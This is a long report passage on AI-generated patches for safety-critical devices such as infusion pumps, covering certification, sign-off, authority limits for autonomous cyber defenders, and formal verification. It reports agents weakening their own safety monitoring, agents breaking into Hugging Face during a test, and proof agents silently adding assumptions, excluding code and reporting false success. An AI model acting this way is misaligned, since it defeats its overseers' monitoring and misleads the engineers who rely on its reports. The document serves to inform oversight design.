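Safety regulation provides a stronger argument for extra evidence. In a joint position published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, nuclear regulators say that testing the finished code is not enough to assess safety-critical software. They also consider the quality of the methods used to specify, design and write it. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so assessors rely partly on evidence that competent people worked carefully. An assessor can ask an engineer why a limit is 256 bytes and what alternatives the engineer considered. A model can also give an explanation, but that may not be the real reason it wrote the code that way.

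If many manufacturers use the same AI model, they could also release the same mistake, such as a faulty length check, in pumps, datalink units and PLCs. Once one copy is found, a record of which model wrote which code would help them find the others.

IEC 61508 already requires part of that record. When a T2 or T3 tool generates an item in the certified baseline, the company must also record information about the tool in that baseline. In aviation, the manufacturer's certification plan must state which tools need qualification and why. But these records are for assessors and regulators, so a hospital or an airline would not learn from them that an AI wrote part of an update.

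Labeling changes as AI-written may not help reviewers much on its own. Pradeep cites an estimate that AI assistants already generate at least 40% of new code in large companies. If most changes carry the label, reviewers can't use it to decide which ones need the most attention.

It may be more useful to grade a change by what the AI was allowed to do. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, its impact and how easily people can observe its output. Thomas and Wagner warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. By these measures, an agent that suggests a five-line patch to an engineer is fairly low risk. An agent that decides which old tests still apply is riskier, because a reviewer who can see a wrong line may not notice a missing test.

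### Who signs, and what does the signature mean?

The manufacturer is responsible for the change, even if AI wrote it. An applicant for a US aircraft approval must certify that it has complied with the rules. A design organisation approved by EASA must have each compliance document verified and signed by someone who did not create it. The FAA's AI roadmap warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with people.

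FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of letting a model's developer file information about the model with the agency, so that device makers can refer to it in their applications. But the filing would not mean that FDA had approved the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

Liability also falls mainly on the manufacturer. A new EU directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured patient who sues a pump maker must generally show that the pump was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The maker may also be liable if the defect is a missing security update that it could have supplied, so it can face claims for leaving a flaw open as well as for releasing a bad patch. In the United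 States, executives can face criminal charges for some violations of FDA law that they had the power to prevent, under a 1975 Supreme Court decision.

Inside a company, responsibility is less clear. In an Aikido Security survey cited by Pradeep, 53% of respondents blamed the security team for failures involving AI-written software, 45% blamed the developer and 42% blamed whoever merged the code. The figures total more than 100%, so some respondents must have blamed more than one group.

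A signature is most useful if the person who signs has read and understood the change. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers spent roughly 44 minutes on each patch, about as long as the contest systems took to produce one. A system running day and night at that speed would write 32 patches a day. An engineer who can review carefully for six hours a day would finish about eight, so the company would need four reviewers for each system, every day of the week. One engineer reviewing all 32 would have 11 minutes for each. The 44 minutes cover only checking whether the patch is right, not the impact analysis or the documents.

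If a manufacturer's engineers read only a sample of the patches and sign for the rest, there may be faulty patches that nobody has read. Under the 61508 Association's checklist, outside assessors also verify only a representative sample of the safety requirements, but they can do so because the manufacturer should have reviewed all of them. If one patch in five is wrong and engineers read eight of the day's 32, they would sign for about five wrong patches that they had never seen.

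If an engineer signs a patch without reading it, the signature shows only that the engineer trusts the agent and the automatic checks. Tool qualification is supposed to justify that kind of trust, but the company would have qualified neither the agent nor the checks. The company could instead limit how many patches each engineer signs in a day and have them start with the patches for the most dangerous flaws. The equipment would need some other protection while the remaining patches wait.

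## What should an autonomous defender do before a verified fix exists?

An autonomous defender can often protect a device without changing its software, by blocking an attacker's messages or disconnecting the device. This can be done within seconds, while a verified fix takes weeks. But these measures can also hurt people, for example when a new firewall rule stops a patient monitor from sending alarms to the nurses' station. Hospitals, airlines and industrial plants therefore need to decide in advance what a defender may do without human approval.

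Defenders can't have a person approve every step, because attacks are now too fast. In one intrusion that Google investigated, an attacker's agent tested 27 cloud permissions in 23 seconds, according to Ampyx Cyber. CISA has called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026).

### Eight possible actions

The table starts with the action that disturbs the certified baseline least.

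| Action | What it protects | How it can cause harm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Nothing directly, but people start to investigate | False alarms distract staff | Nothing to undo |
| Collect evidence | The chance to find the cause and other affected devices | Probing an old controller can crash it | Stop collecting |
| Filter traffic (virtual patch) | The flaw, against attacks the filter recognises | The filter drops a valid command or an alarm | Delete the rule, in seconds |
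| Cut remote access | Everything an outside intruder could reach that way | The supplier's engineer cannot log in to help | Restore access, in minutes |
| Isolate the device | The device, against all network attacks | Staff lose remote readings and alarms | Reconnect it, after checking that the network is clean |
| Disable a function | The flaw, if only that function uses the faulty code | Patients or operators lose the function | Change the setting back, sometimes with a restart |
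| Return to an earlier approved version | Against flaws that a later version introduced | Old faults come back | Reload the later version |
| Install an unverified patch | The flaw, if the patch is right | Unknown faults, perhaps in every device at once | Reload the old version, if the device still starts |

Every measure down to and including isolation does not change the device's software or settings, although isolation changes the conditions in which the device operates. Disabling a function changes an approved setting, and an unverified patch leaves the device running unapproved software.

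### Alerts and evidence

The safest way to monitor a pump is to have a network switch copy its traffic to the defender, so the defender never has to send the pump anything. The defender should not be able to alter the records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other agencies, recommends keeping agents where they cannot write to logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request first.

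Alerts do harm when most of them are false. Suppose a detector checks each of 10,000 pumps once a day and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, or about once a day. If a real attack happens once a year, only one alarm in 366 is real, and a defender that disconnected a pump at every alarm would almost always be wrong. The defender could instead wait for a second, independent check to confirm the attack. If that check gives a false alarm one time in 100 and both checks catch every real attack, there are about four false alarms a year for each real one, so roughly one alarm in five is real.

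### How a virtual patch works

A hospital can install a virtual patch by putting a firewall on the only network route to its pumps. An ordinary firewall filters messages mainly by source and destination. One with deep packet inspection also checks their contents, so it can drop a drug-library message longer than 256 bytes before it reaches the faulty parser. Lee points out that operational technology usually connects to only a few other machines, so the hospital can also block connections from all others. Lee still considers the approved patch the best option where one exists.

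A filter can miss an attack. Networks split long messages into packets, and a firewall that measures each packet separately may let a 300-byte message through in two halves. The firewall also can't read encrypted traffic without the key. A filter can also block too much. If the rule drops messages of 256 bytes or more, it has the same fault as the agent's patch and stops a valid command. But an engineer can delete a bad rule in seconds, and the pump still runs its approved software.

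Before turning the rule on, the defender can run it against a month of recorded traffic and count the valid messages it would have blocked. The recording may not contain rare messages, such as the hospital's yearly full library update. Staff also have to choose whether a failed firewall lets everything through, which exposes the pumps, or blocks everything, which may silence alarms.

### Isolation in steps

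Isolation does not have to happen all at once. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which CISA and other agencies published jointly in July, gives an example for a fictitious electricity company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on site from reaching them from other networks.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and the business network.
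4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what triggers each step. An agent could probably take the first step at night without affecting the power supply. Complete isolation interrupts the exchange of data with neighbouring utilities and requires staff to do some work by hand.

Isolation can also fail unexpectedly, because a control system may rely on a server on the business network to get the time or check passwords. Testing the isolation of a single system can miss such dependencies, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing all the vital systems. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan.

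Isolation becomes riskier the longer it lasts. The isolated machines miss security patches, and staff carry files in on USB sticks, which may be infected. The computer that scans the sticks may also be missing updates.

Specialists disagree about how to separate the networks. Lee suggests virtual local area networks (VLANs), which divide one physical network into several through software settings. *CI Fortify* accepts them only as a temporary measure on the way to physical separation or strong encryption. An attacker who takes over the equipment that controls the VLANs can undo the separation. The stricter view is more convincing when an autonomous defender is in use, because the defender needs access to the VLAN settings and anyone who took it over could reconnect the networks.

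### Changing the device

A hospital could turn off wireless drug-library updates on its pumps and have nurses enter new dose limits by hand. This is safe only if the manufacturer has tested the pump with these updates off. For example, the same network service might also set the pump's clock, and without it the pump would record the wrong times for doses.

Returning to an earlier version, as airlines did with the A320, requires a restart and helps only if that version lacks the flaw.

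### When switching off is dangerous

Engineers call a condition a safe state if a system can remain in it without hurting anyone. A packaging machine is usually safe when it stops, so if a defender shuts it down by mistake, the owner loses only some production.

A ventilator cannot safely stop while it is breathing for a patient. If it does, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes unless someone takes over with a hand-squeezed bag. An aircraft in flight cannot stop either, so its designers provide backup computers that take over when one fails. A defender that switched off all of these computers because they shared a flaw would do more harm than most attackers could.

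Many systems can be stopped safely only in part or under some conditions. A nuclear reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6% of its full-power heat, so its cooling must keep running. In a chemical reactor, closing the feed valve may be safe, but stopping the stirrer can let heat build up. An infusion pump can safely stop delivering some drugs but not others.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on when it is taken. Switching off an airliner's datalink unit at the gate is a nuisance, but doing so over the ocean removes one of the crew's few ways to contact controllers. A defender that monitors only network traffic lacks this context, which a nurse, pilot or plant operator has.

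### Official advice

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent information and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control requires staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, a skill they may lose if they rely on AI.

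The agencies do not explain whether blocking network traffic counts as a safety decision. It does if the blocked message is an alarm. Engineers should make the safety decision when they approve a filter rule, and the agent should only recognise when the rule applies.

Newer advice fits this approach. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to allow only autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It wants a person to approve high-impact changes, including restoring a system or rolling back its data. It also sees a use for AI in running several prepared response plans at machine speed during an attack, while people oversee the most serious decisions.

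In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations be able to halt an agent mid-task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* adds that operators or designers, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They should classify each action by its impact, likelihood and ease of reversal.

All of this advice is voluntary, and none of it gives numerical limits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar position in *One does not simply defend agentically*, which argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. One reason is that an attacker can let an agent fail a hundred times with little consequence, while a hospital has to deal with the effects of every mistake its agent makes.

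In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A defender's limits therefore have to be enforced outside the model, because a written instruction such as "never block alarms" is not enough. The firewall should accept only rules from an approved list, and the agent should have no account on the alarm system and no way to change its own permissions.

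### A rule for authority

Four things decide whether an agent should act before a person answers: how likely the attack is to be real, how fast it will do damage, how bad the damage would be, and how much harm the action does before someone can undo it. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real and *q* the probability that a real attack does its damage before a person responds. Let *H* be the harm from that damage and *C* the harm from the action. If the action would stop the attack, the agent should go ahead when

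*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

For the alarm with a one in five chance of being real, suppose an engineer answers within 30 minutes, a real attack has a one in ten chance of succeeding in that time, and a successful attack does 500 points of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 500, or 10 points. If filtering the traffic does 1 point of harm and disconnecting a ward's pumps does 5, the agent should do either without asking. If stopping the pumps does 200 points of harm, the agent should not stop them without asking, even if the attack is certain to be real, because the expected harm from waiting would then be only 50 points.

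If the engineer instead answers in three minutes and the attacker's chance of succeeding first falls to one in 100, the expected loss from waiting is 1 point. Without approval, disconnecting the pumps is then no longer worthwhile, and filtering is only as good as waiting. A hospital with an engineer on duty all night can therefore give its agent less authority than a hospital that has to wake one.

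All these numbers are invented, and an agent should not estimate them during an attack. It may be wrong, and an attacker may be able to feed it false evidence. Engineers and clinicians should work through the sum beforehand for each type of device and turn the results into fixed permissions, along these lines:

| Authority | Actions |
|---|---|
| Approved in advance | Alert staff; copy traffic; apply a filter rule from a tested list; cut remote access; isolate a few devices that work safely without a network |
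| A named person approves each time | Probe a device; isolate a device that sends alarms or takes remote commands; isolate a whole ward or plant; disable a function; return to an earlier approved version |
| Barred to the agent | Stop equipment that must keep running; install an unverified patch; change a safety controller; silence an alarm; delete logs; change its own permissions |

The named person should know what the equipment is doing at that moment. This might be the nurse in charge of a hospital ward or the shift supervisor at a refinery. A security analyst can judge whether an attack is real but may not know that a patient depends on the device.

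Staff also need a quick way to overrule the agent. Hospitals already have "break-glass" access to patient records, where a clinician gets in immediately and the reason is checked afterwards. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven describes it in the interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026). A nurse could similarly reconnect an isolated monitor at once and explain later. Preuveneers warns that busy clinicians are ideal targets for phishing, so an override that requires pressing a button on the device would be safer than one that requires a password.

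### When no one answers

The agent should never treat silence as approval. If the named person does not respond, it should call a deputy, keep any reversible protection in place and take no action beyond those permitted in advance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The agent should stop only its own work and leave a device such as a ventilator running.

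Someone should also decide in advance what happens to a temporary measure once it is in place. A filter can usually stay until someone reviews it, but isolating a patient monitor cuts off its remote alarms, and patients become less safe with every hour that passes without anyone watching. The agent should not isolate the monitor unless someone is available to watch at the bedside instead.

If a defender isolates devices automatically, an attacker could get hundreds of them disconnected by faking attacks on them. A fixed limit, such as five devices an hour and never two in the same room, would reduce the damage from both faked attacks and the defender's own mistakes, because it would disconnect only a few devices before anyone noticed. But a real attack on the whole fleet would quickly require more isolations than the limit allows, so the hospital still needs someone on call at all hours.

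### Tests of autonomous defenders

Most published tests of autonomous defenders use simulations. In 2022 a defence research programme run by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US held the second CAGE Challenge, in which software agents defended a simulated factory network. An attacking program started on an office computer and tried to reach the server that the factory depended on. The defender lost 10 points for each turn the attacker disrupted that server, and 1 point each time the defender wiped a computer and restored a clean copy.

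With those scores, restoring a computer is worthwhile if it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a single turn of disruption. An agent trained on those scores will learn to restore computers readily. That may suit an office server, but a restart could be the most harmful event possible for a ventilator. Because the scores determine what the agent learns, clinicians or plant engineers should help set them.

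In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024), Alec Wilson and colleagues came closer to real control systems by simulating the system that monitors and controls a ship's machinery. They trained several agents to defend it together by trial and error. Agents that learned from a shared assessment of their choices reached the maximum average score of 1 after 800,000 training steps, while agents that learned separately averaged 0.966 after a million.

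The researchers then made the attack alerts unreliable. The defenders still won in more than 99.5% of simulated attacks when 90% of alerts worked, and in more than 97.5% when 75% did. This is encouraging, because real sensors also miss attacks. But the agents trained and competed in the same simulator, which may not represent a real ship's worn parts, unusual manoeuvres or crew. A shipowner would also want to know how often the agents disconnect healthy machinery.

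CISA and its partners recommend trying an AI system on test equipment first, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. For the pumps, that would mean connecting real ones to a simulated hospital network and counting lost alarms and interrupted doses as well as blocked attacks.

### Could an emergency justify an unverified patch?

The best argument for an exception is that verification protects nobody if attackers destroy the equipment first. Suppose a water company controls 200 unstaffed pumping stations by radio, and attackers have got into the radio network and are disabling two stations a day. The company cannot filter out their commands, which look like its own, and it has too few people to run every station by hand. A full check of the patch might take 30 days, during which the company would lose 60 stations. If the patch had a 1 in 500 chance of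 disabling each station, installing it today would disable fewer than one on average. Even if attackers had a 41% chance of getting around the patch, as in the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues, it would still save about 35 stations.

One objection is that nobody would know the 1 in 500 figure for an untested patch. If the patch has a fault that affects every station, the company could lose all 200 in an afternoon. People under attack are also poor judges of whether they have run out of alternatives. Finally, an attacker can fake an emergency. If a controller accepts unverified software whenever an agent declares an emergency, the attacker only has to convince the agent. The exception would make every controller less secure, including those that nobody ever attacks.

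Regulators have relaxed approval in an emergency without giving up testing. In March 2020, when hospitals feared a shortage of ventilators, the FDA let manufacturers make some software changes without a new 510(k), but still recommended that they validate the changes.

On balance, an exception seems justified only if all of these conditions hold:

- Attackers are already causing serious harm, or there is strong evidence that they will within hours.
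- Filtering, isolation, manual operation and an earlier version have failed or would do more harm.
- The equipment is in a safe state, or a spare has taken over, while staff install the patch.
- Staff try the patch on one device first and can reload the old version.
- A named person at the manufacturer and another at the site approve it, and the device still checks the manufacturer's signature.

A water company might meet the conditions for installing an unverified fix by patching one station while a crew runs it by hand. An aircraft in flight could never meet them. A hospital rarely would, because most pumps can deliver drugs while disconnected from the network. The agent can write the patch and gather the evidence, but people should decide whether the emergency is real.

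### The pump, hour by hour

Suppose a hospital has 400 infusion pumps with the faulty parser, and they are the model whose network processor can change a dose. At 02:00, a computer in the billing department sends one of the pumps a 300-byte message. The times below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent notices two signs of attack: billing computers never contact pumps, and no valid message is longer than 256 bytes. It saves a copy of the traffic. | Agent, with advance approval |
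| 02:01 | It alerts the ward's nurse in charge and the security engineer on call. It applies a filter that lets only the drug-library server contact the pumps and drops messages over 256 bytes. | Agent, with advance approval |
| 02:04 | The nurse checks the patient, swaps the pump for a spare and takes the suspect pump off the network. It stays switched on to preserve the evidence in its memory. | Nurse |
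| 02:11 | The engineer has not answered. The agent calls the deputy and cuts suppliers' remote access. | Agent, with advance approval |
| 02:25 | The deputy finds that the attacker has also logged in to the drug-library server, which the filter still trusts. The hospital isolates all 400 pumps. | Deputy and night nurse manager |
| 02:40 | The pumps keep delivering drugs. Nurses compare every pump's settings with the prescription and make extra rounds, because alarms no longer reach the nurses' station. | Nurse manager |
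| 05:00 | The manufacturer's own agent uses the recorded traffic to find the missing length check, and writes a patch. The manufacturer keeps it for testing. | Manufacturer |
| 08:00 | The manufacturer confirms that every earlier version has the same flaw, so going back would not help. | Manufacturer |
| 14:00 the next day | Staff have rebuilt the library server. They test the filter with a month of valid messages, plus one of exactly 256 bytes, and reconnect one ward. | Security engineer and ward nurse |
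| Day 3 | The other wards are back on the network, behind the filter. | Security engineer and nurse manager |
| Day 30 | The manufacturer releases a verified, signed fix. | Manufacturer |
| Day 31 | Technicians install it on ten pumps that are not in use. | Hospital's equipment manager |
| Day 33 | The ten pumps work normally, and technicians start on the rest between patients. | Hospital's equipment manager |

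At 05:00 the hospital has a possible patch and a known attacker, but no emergency that would justify installing the patch. Isolation is already stopping the attack, though it creates extra work for the nurses. The manufacturer can use the following weeks to find the mistake in the agent's length check.

The filter alone would not have been enough, because it trusted a server that the attacker had taken over. An agent that watched only the pumps might have reported the attack as blocked. The deputy found the problem by looking at logs from the rest of the network, and an agent could do the same if the hospital let it read them.

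Updating the 400 pumps at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours of work. The filter has to stay until technicians have updated every pump, including any spares in storerooms. The hospital should keep the rule that only the library server may contact the pumps, because that rule also protects against flaws nobody has found yet.

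## Can safety evidence be produced as fast as the fix?

In the hospital example, the manufacturer had a possible patch three hours after the attack but did not release a verified one until day 30. Automation could probably cut the 30 days to about ten, because much of the work is analysis, paperwork and review. Tests with real pumps would take most of the remaining time.

### Changing fewer bytes

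A one-line change to source code can alter much of the compiled program. If the pump's manufacturer adds a length check and rebuilds the software, the compiler inserts a few instructions and all the code after them moves to new addresses. Instructions that refer to the moved code then change too. *Minimal Binary Patching for Safety-Critical Systems* (Awadhutkar, Tamrawi and Sauceda, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which one source change altered thousands of bytes after recompiling, while making the same change directly in the compiled program altered only a few.

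Engineers call this a micropatch. For the pump, a tool could overwrite one instruction in the message function with a jump to an unused area of memory. New code there would check the length and either return an error or carry out the overwritten instruction and jump back. All other code would stay in place, so engineers could compare the old and new files to confirm that the clock and alarm code had not changed. They would also avoid any changes introduced by a newer compiler.

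Micropatches can help with old devices whose source code or build tools no longer exist. *Match & Mend* (2025) describes a tool that automatically patches known flaws in software for 32-bit ARM processors, without the manufacturer's help. Someone still has to extract the software from the device and reinstall it afterwards.

DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme went further and aimed to prove that a patch leaves a system's other functions intact. According to DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025), these proofs reduce the time to test and deploy a patched system "from months to days", but the summary gives no measurements. The programme's partners included the engine maker Cummins and two NASA centres. Colorado State University's *Systems engineering researchers receive DARPA grant to evaluate micropatching for improved cybersecurity* describes a plan to test the patches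 on truck-like systems in a laboratory.

Changing a few bytes can still change behaviour a lot. The correct check (`>`) and the faulty one (`>=`) compile to almost the same instructions, so a file comparison would make both patches look equally harmless. Unchanged code can also start to misbehave, for example if the extra jump makes a time-critical function late, or if a function waits for a message that the parser now rejects. Engineers still have to run tests, though they can use the comparison to decide where to test.

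A micropatched program also no longer matches its source code. An aircraft manufacturer would have to trace the added instructions to a requirement, and the next ordinary build would lose the fix unless someone corrected the source too.

### What a proof covers

Unlike testing, formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement, called a specification, for every input the statement covers. A person or an AI agent writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. This suits AI well because the checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so the manufacturer has to trust the checker and the specification but not the agent.

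Whether the proof is useful depends on the specification. The table shows three possible specifications for the pump's message function, the last based on a misreading of the requirement.

| Specification | Agent's patch (`>=`, returns "success") | Corrected patch (`>`, returns an error) |
|---|---|---|
| No message can write outside the 256-byte block | Provable | Provable |
| Messages of up to 256 bytes reach the command function; longer ones return an error | Not provable | Provable |
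| Messages under 256 bytes reach the command function; all others return "success" | Provable | Not provable |

An agent that proved only the first specification would show that the attack no longer works, but the pump would still ignore a valid command. Using the third specification, the agent would certify the fault and reject the correct patch.

None of the three specifications limits how long the function takes, so a patch could meet any of them and still make the pump miss a deadline. The proofs also depend on the hardware working as described, so they would not cover a memory error caused by radiation, like the one Airbus suspected in the A320. A proof about the source code also depends on the compiler translating that code correctly.

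A proved theorem can leave out important properties of the software. According to Lean (2026), an AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller.

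### Proofs that AI has written for real software

Until recently, proofs of this kind took far too long to help with an urgent patch. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, whose original proof took about 20 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a small language model could prove 51.67% of 660 theorems from that project. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that a system combining a language model with conventional proof tools proved up to 77.6% of a different set of seL4 theorems. In both cases, people had already worked out what to prove.

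By autumn, AI agents were helping to verify whole systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of kernel code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 per line of kernel code. It also uncovered 11 bugs. The proof checker Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them.

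One of their theorems states that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of errors, even if several processor cores run at once or the power fails at any moment. But the theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a frozen computer would satisfy it. Similarly, an infusion pump that never delivered any drug would meet a specification that said only "never exceed the dose limit".

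In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The system, OSS-Verify, turns a fuzzing harness that the library's developers have already written into a theorem that the program never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. An agent then tries to prove the theorem. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, the system generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent starts again. OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes could trigger.

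This is close to what a device manufacturer would want, because the same process produces the patch and some of its evidence. OSS-Verify also penalises patches, to discourage the agent from rewriting the program until it cannot crash, and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. Such a proof would be useful for change impact analysis. For the corrected pump patch, it would show that only messages longer than 256 bytes are affected. For the agent's original patch, it would show that messages of exactly 256 bytes are affected too, so an engineer could ask why.

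In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) identify the specification as the weakness. A fuzzing harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that order. In their example, OSS-Verify can prove that a harness never crashes when it opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it. But if a program makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte source, the second goes 16 bytes past the end, because the library checks each request against the source's total size instead of the bytes remaining. Lim and colleagues have published harnesses that try every permitted order of calls for 29 libraries. Proofs for these harnesses are much harder, and the team offers them as a challenge to other researchers.

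OSS-Verify's model of the computer covers only single-threaded Linux programs on RISC-V processors. A pump manufacturer would need a similar model of its own device, including the timers and interrupts its software depends on.

The closest thing to a comparison of effort for security software comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), in which agents wrote and verified software in SPARK, a language that high-integrity industries already use. For one encryption scheme, supervising the agent took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. The agent reduced human working time about fortyfold, or about twentyfold once review and preparation are included. This is a single comparison, and the proof showed only that the program had no run-time errors such as overflows, not that it encrypted correctly.

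### Repairing a proof after a change

A manufacturer that has proved version 4.2 of a pump's software cannot assume the proof still holds for version 4.3. DARPA's *Proof Engineering, Adaptation, Repair, and Learning for Software* says that any update can invalidate a proof and that repairing the proof can take significant effort.

How much of a proof needs repair depends on what changed. Large proofs treat each function separately, and each function's proof relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls. If an engineer makes the parser faster without changing its specification, only the parser's own proof needs attention. But if the parser now returns an error for long messages, all the functions that call it must handle the error, and their proofs may fail too. The checker lists the proofs that fail, which gives engineers part of the impact analysis automatically, but the list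 covers only effects that somebody has specified.

Changing the specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 project, because many other proofs depended on them. Each round of revisions to the system-call specifications took about an hour, and the problems tended to appear one at a time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich sped this up by having several agents criticise a design before trying to prove it. One agent had been stuck on a proof for about two days. After two other agents reviewed its design around ten times in a few hours, it finished the proof in about two hours.

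A new version of a proof tool can also break existing proofs. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, had to update the proofs for its memory management module eight times in six months to keep up with new versions of the proof tool. An AI system then wrote proofs for 23 functions in the module that nobody had verified before, and the developers accepted them. In some cases, people first had to correct the specification. A manufacturer could avoid the repeated updates by freezing its proof tools, as it already freezes its compiler.

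DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme that aims to make this work possible for ordinary engineers. Its tools would guide developers towards software that is easy to prove and reduce the work of repairing proofs. Collins Aerospace (2026), a contractor on the programme, suggests having language models write higher-level descriptions that people can inspect more easily, such as a specification of a data format. For the pump, an engineer could read one line that gives the permitted length as 1 to 256 bytes, and a separate tool could generate the parser from that line.

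An agent asked to repair a proof may instead change what is being proved. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), an account of repairing the proof of a memory management program, warns that the checker can certify the wrong property if a theorem is silently weakened. One of the xv6 agents altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not noticed. One of Philipp's agents turned statements it could not prove into assumptions and reported success. When Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding whole sections of code from the proof.

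A manufacturer therefore has to review every change to a specification or an assumption, even if nobody reads the proof. The xv6 project's build system automatically lists the assumptions behind the main theorem, which makes new ones easy to spot.

### Evidence that updates with each build

Proofs are only part of the evidence, and experts must read and judge the rest. GE Research (2022) said that recertifying a modest code change in a large military or industrial system can take up to a year and $5 million. It gave these figures while announcing a $10.5 million project to reduce that time and cost, so they are better taken as an illustration than as an average.

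The project was part of ARCOS, a DARPA programme to automate the evaluation of software evidence. DARPA's *ARCOS* blames slow certification on the sheer volume of evidence, which can overwhelm experts and lead to superficial reviews, and on the lack of a sound way to reuse the evaluation of a component in another system. The programme's answer was to put evidence and assurance cases in a form that computers can process. Part of the pump's assurance case might look like this:

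```text
Claim: no network message can make the pump exceed its dose limit
    Claim: the parser never writes outside its memory block
        Evidence: proof, checked on version 4.2
    Claim: the motor processor rejects doses above the limit
        Evidence: test report, motor software version 2.7
    Assumption: only the drug-library server can reach the pump
        Evidence: network survey, March
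```

The system records which files each item of evidence depends on. When an engineer builds version 4.3, the system marks the parser's proof as out of date and reruns the checker. The motor software has not changed, so its test report remains valid as long as the motor processor still receives the same kinds of command. If the new proof fails, the system marks the main claim as unsupported, so nobody can release the patch by overlooking an old report.

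Developers already use parts of this approach. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project that connects several verification tools to the library's automatic build process, so the tools rerun as the code changes. ARCOS produced tools for generating evidence and building assurance cases, and Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces that they are available to the public. The announcement does not report how much time the tools have saved in a real certification.

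Some evidence does not depend on the device's software, so a new build cannot refresh it. If a hospital connected the billing department to the pump network in April, the survey from March would be wrong, but the assurance case would still look complete. The assurance-case software can check that every claim has evidence attached, but it cannot judge whether that evidence is good enough. An expert still has to judge whether the three items in the example together support the main claim. Those items do not cover an attacker who has taken over the drug-library server, as happened in the hospital example.

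### When the patch and its evidence share a mistake

An agent could write the pump's patch, the requirement behind it, the tests, the proof and the assurance case within a few hours. Suppose it wrongly assumes that a 256-byte block can hold only messages shorter than 256 bytes. It writes a requirement to reject messages of 256 bytes or more, code that does so, and tests in which the pump accepts 255 bytes and rejects 256. It then proves that the code meets the requirement. Every check passes, although they all rest on the same mistake.

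Philipp describes a real mistake that formal proofs missed. In software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two of the inputs used to derive an encryption key. The code still met every proof obligation because none covered the order of the inputs. The first steps of a connection also worked, and the mistake appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written SSH program.

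Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 patches are faulty and independent tests miss one faulty patch in ten. Twenty faulty patches pass. Now suppose the agent writes the tests as well as the patches, and in half of the faulty cases its tests repeat the misunderstanding behind the patch. All 100 of those patches pass, along with ten of the other faulty ones, for a total of 110. If the agent wrote more tests of the same kind, they might catch those ten but would not catch the 100.

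A second agent helps to some extent. In the xv6 project, the reviewing agents found problems that the first agent had missed, and the third found some that the second had missed. But they could compare the design with the existing code. If the pump's written requirement is wrong, two agents that rely on it are likely to make the same mistake, even if different companies built them.

Real independence requires information that did not come from the patching agent:

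- A person who knows the device approves the requirement before seeing the patch.
- Some of the tests come from elsewhere, such as recorded hospital traffic, the manufacturer's older tests or messages from the real drug-library server.
- The patching agent cannot change the specification, the tests or the list of assumptions.
- The reviewer starts from how the pump should behave, not from the agent's explanation of its patch.

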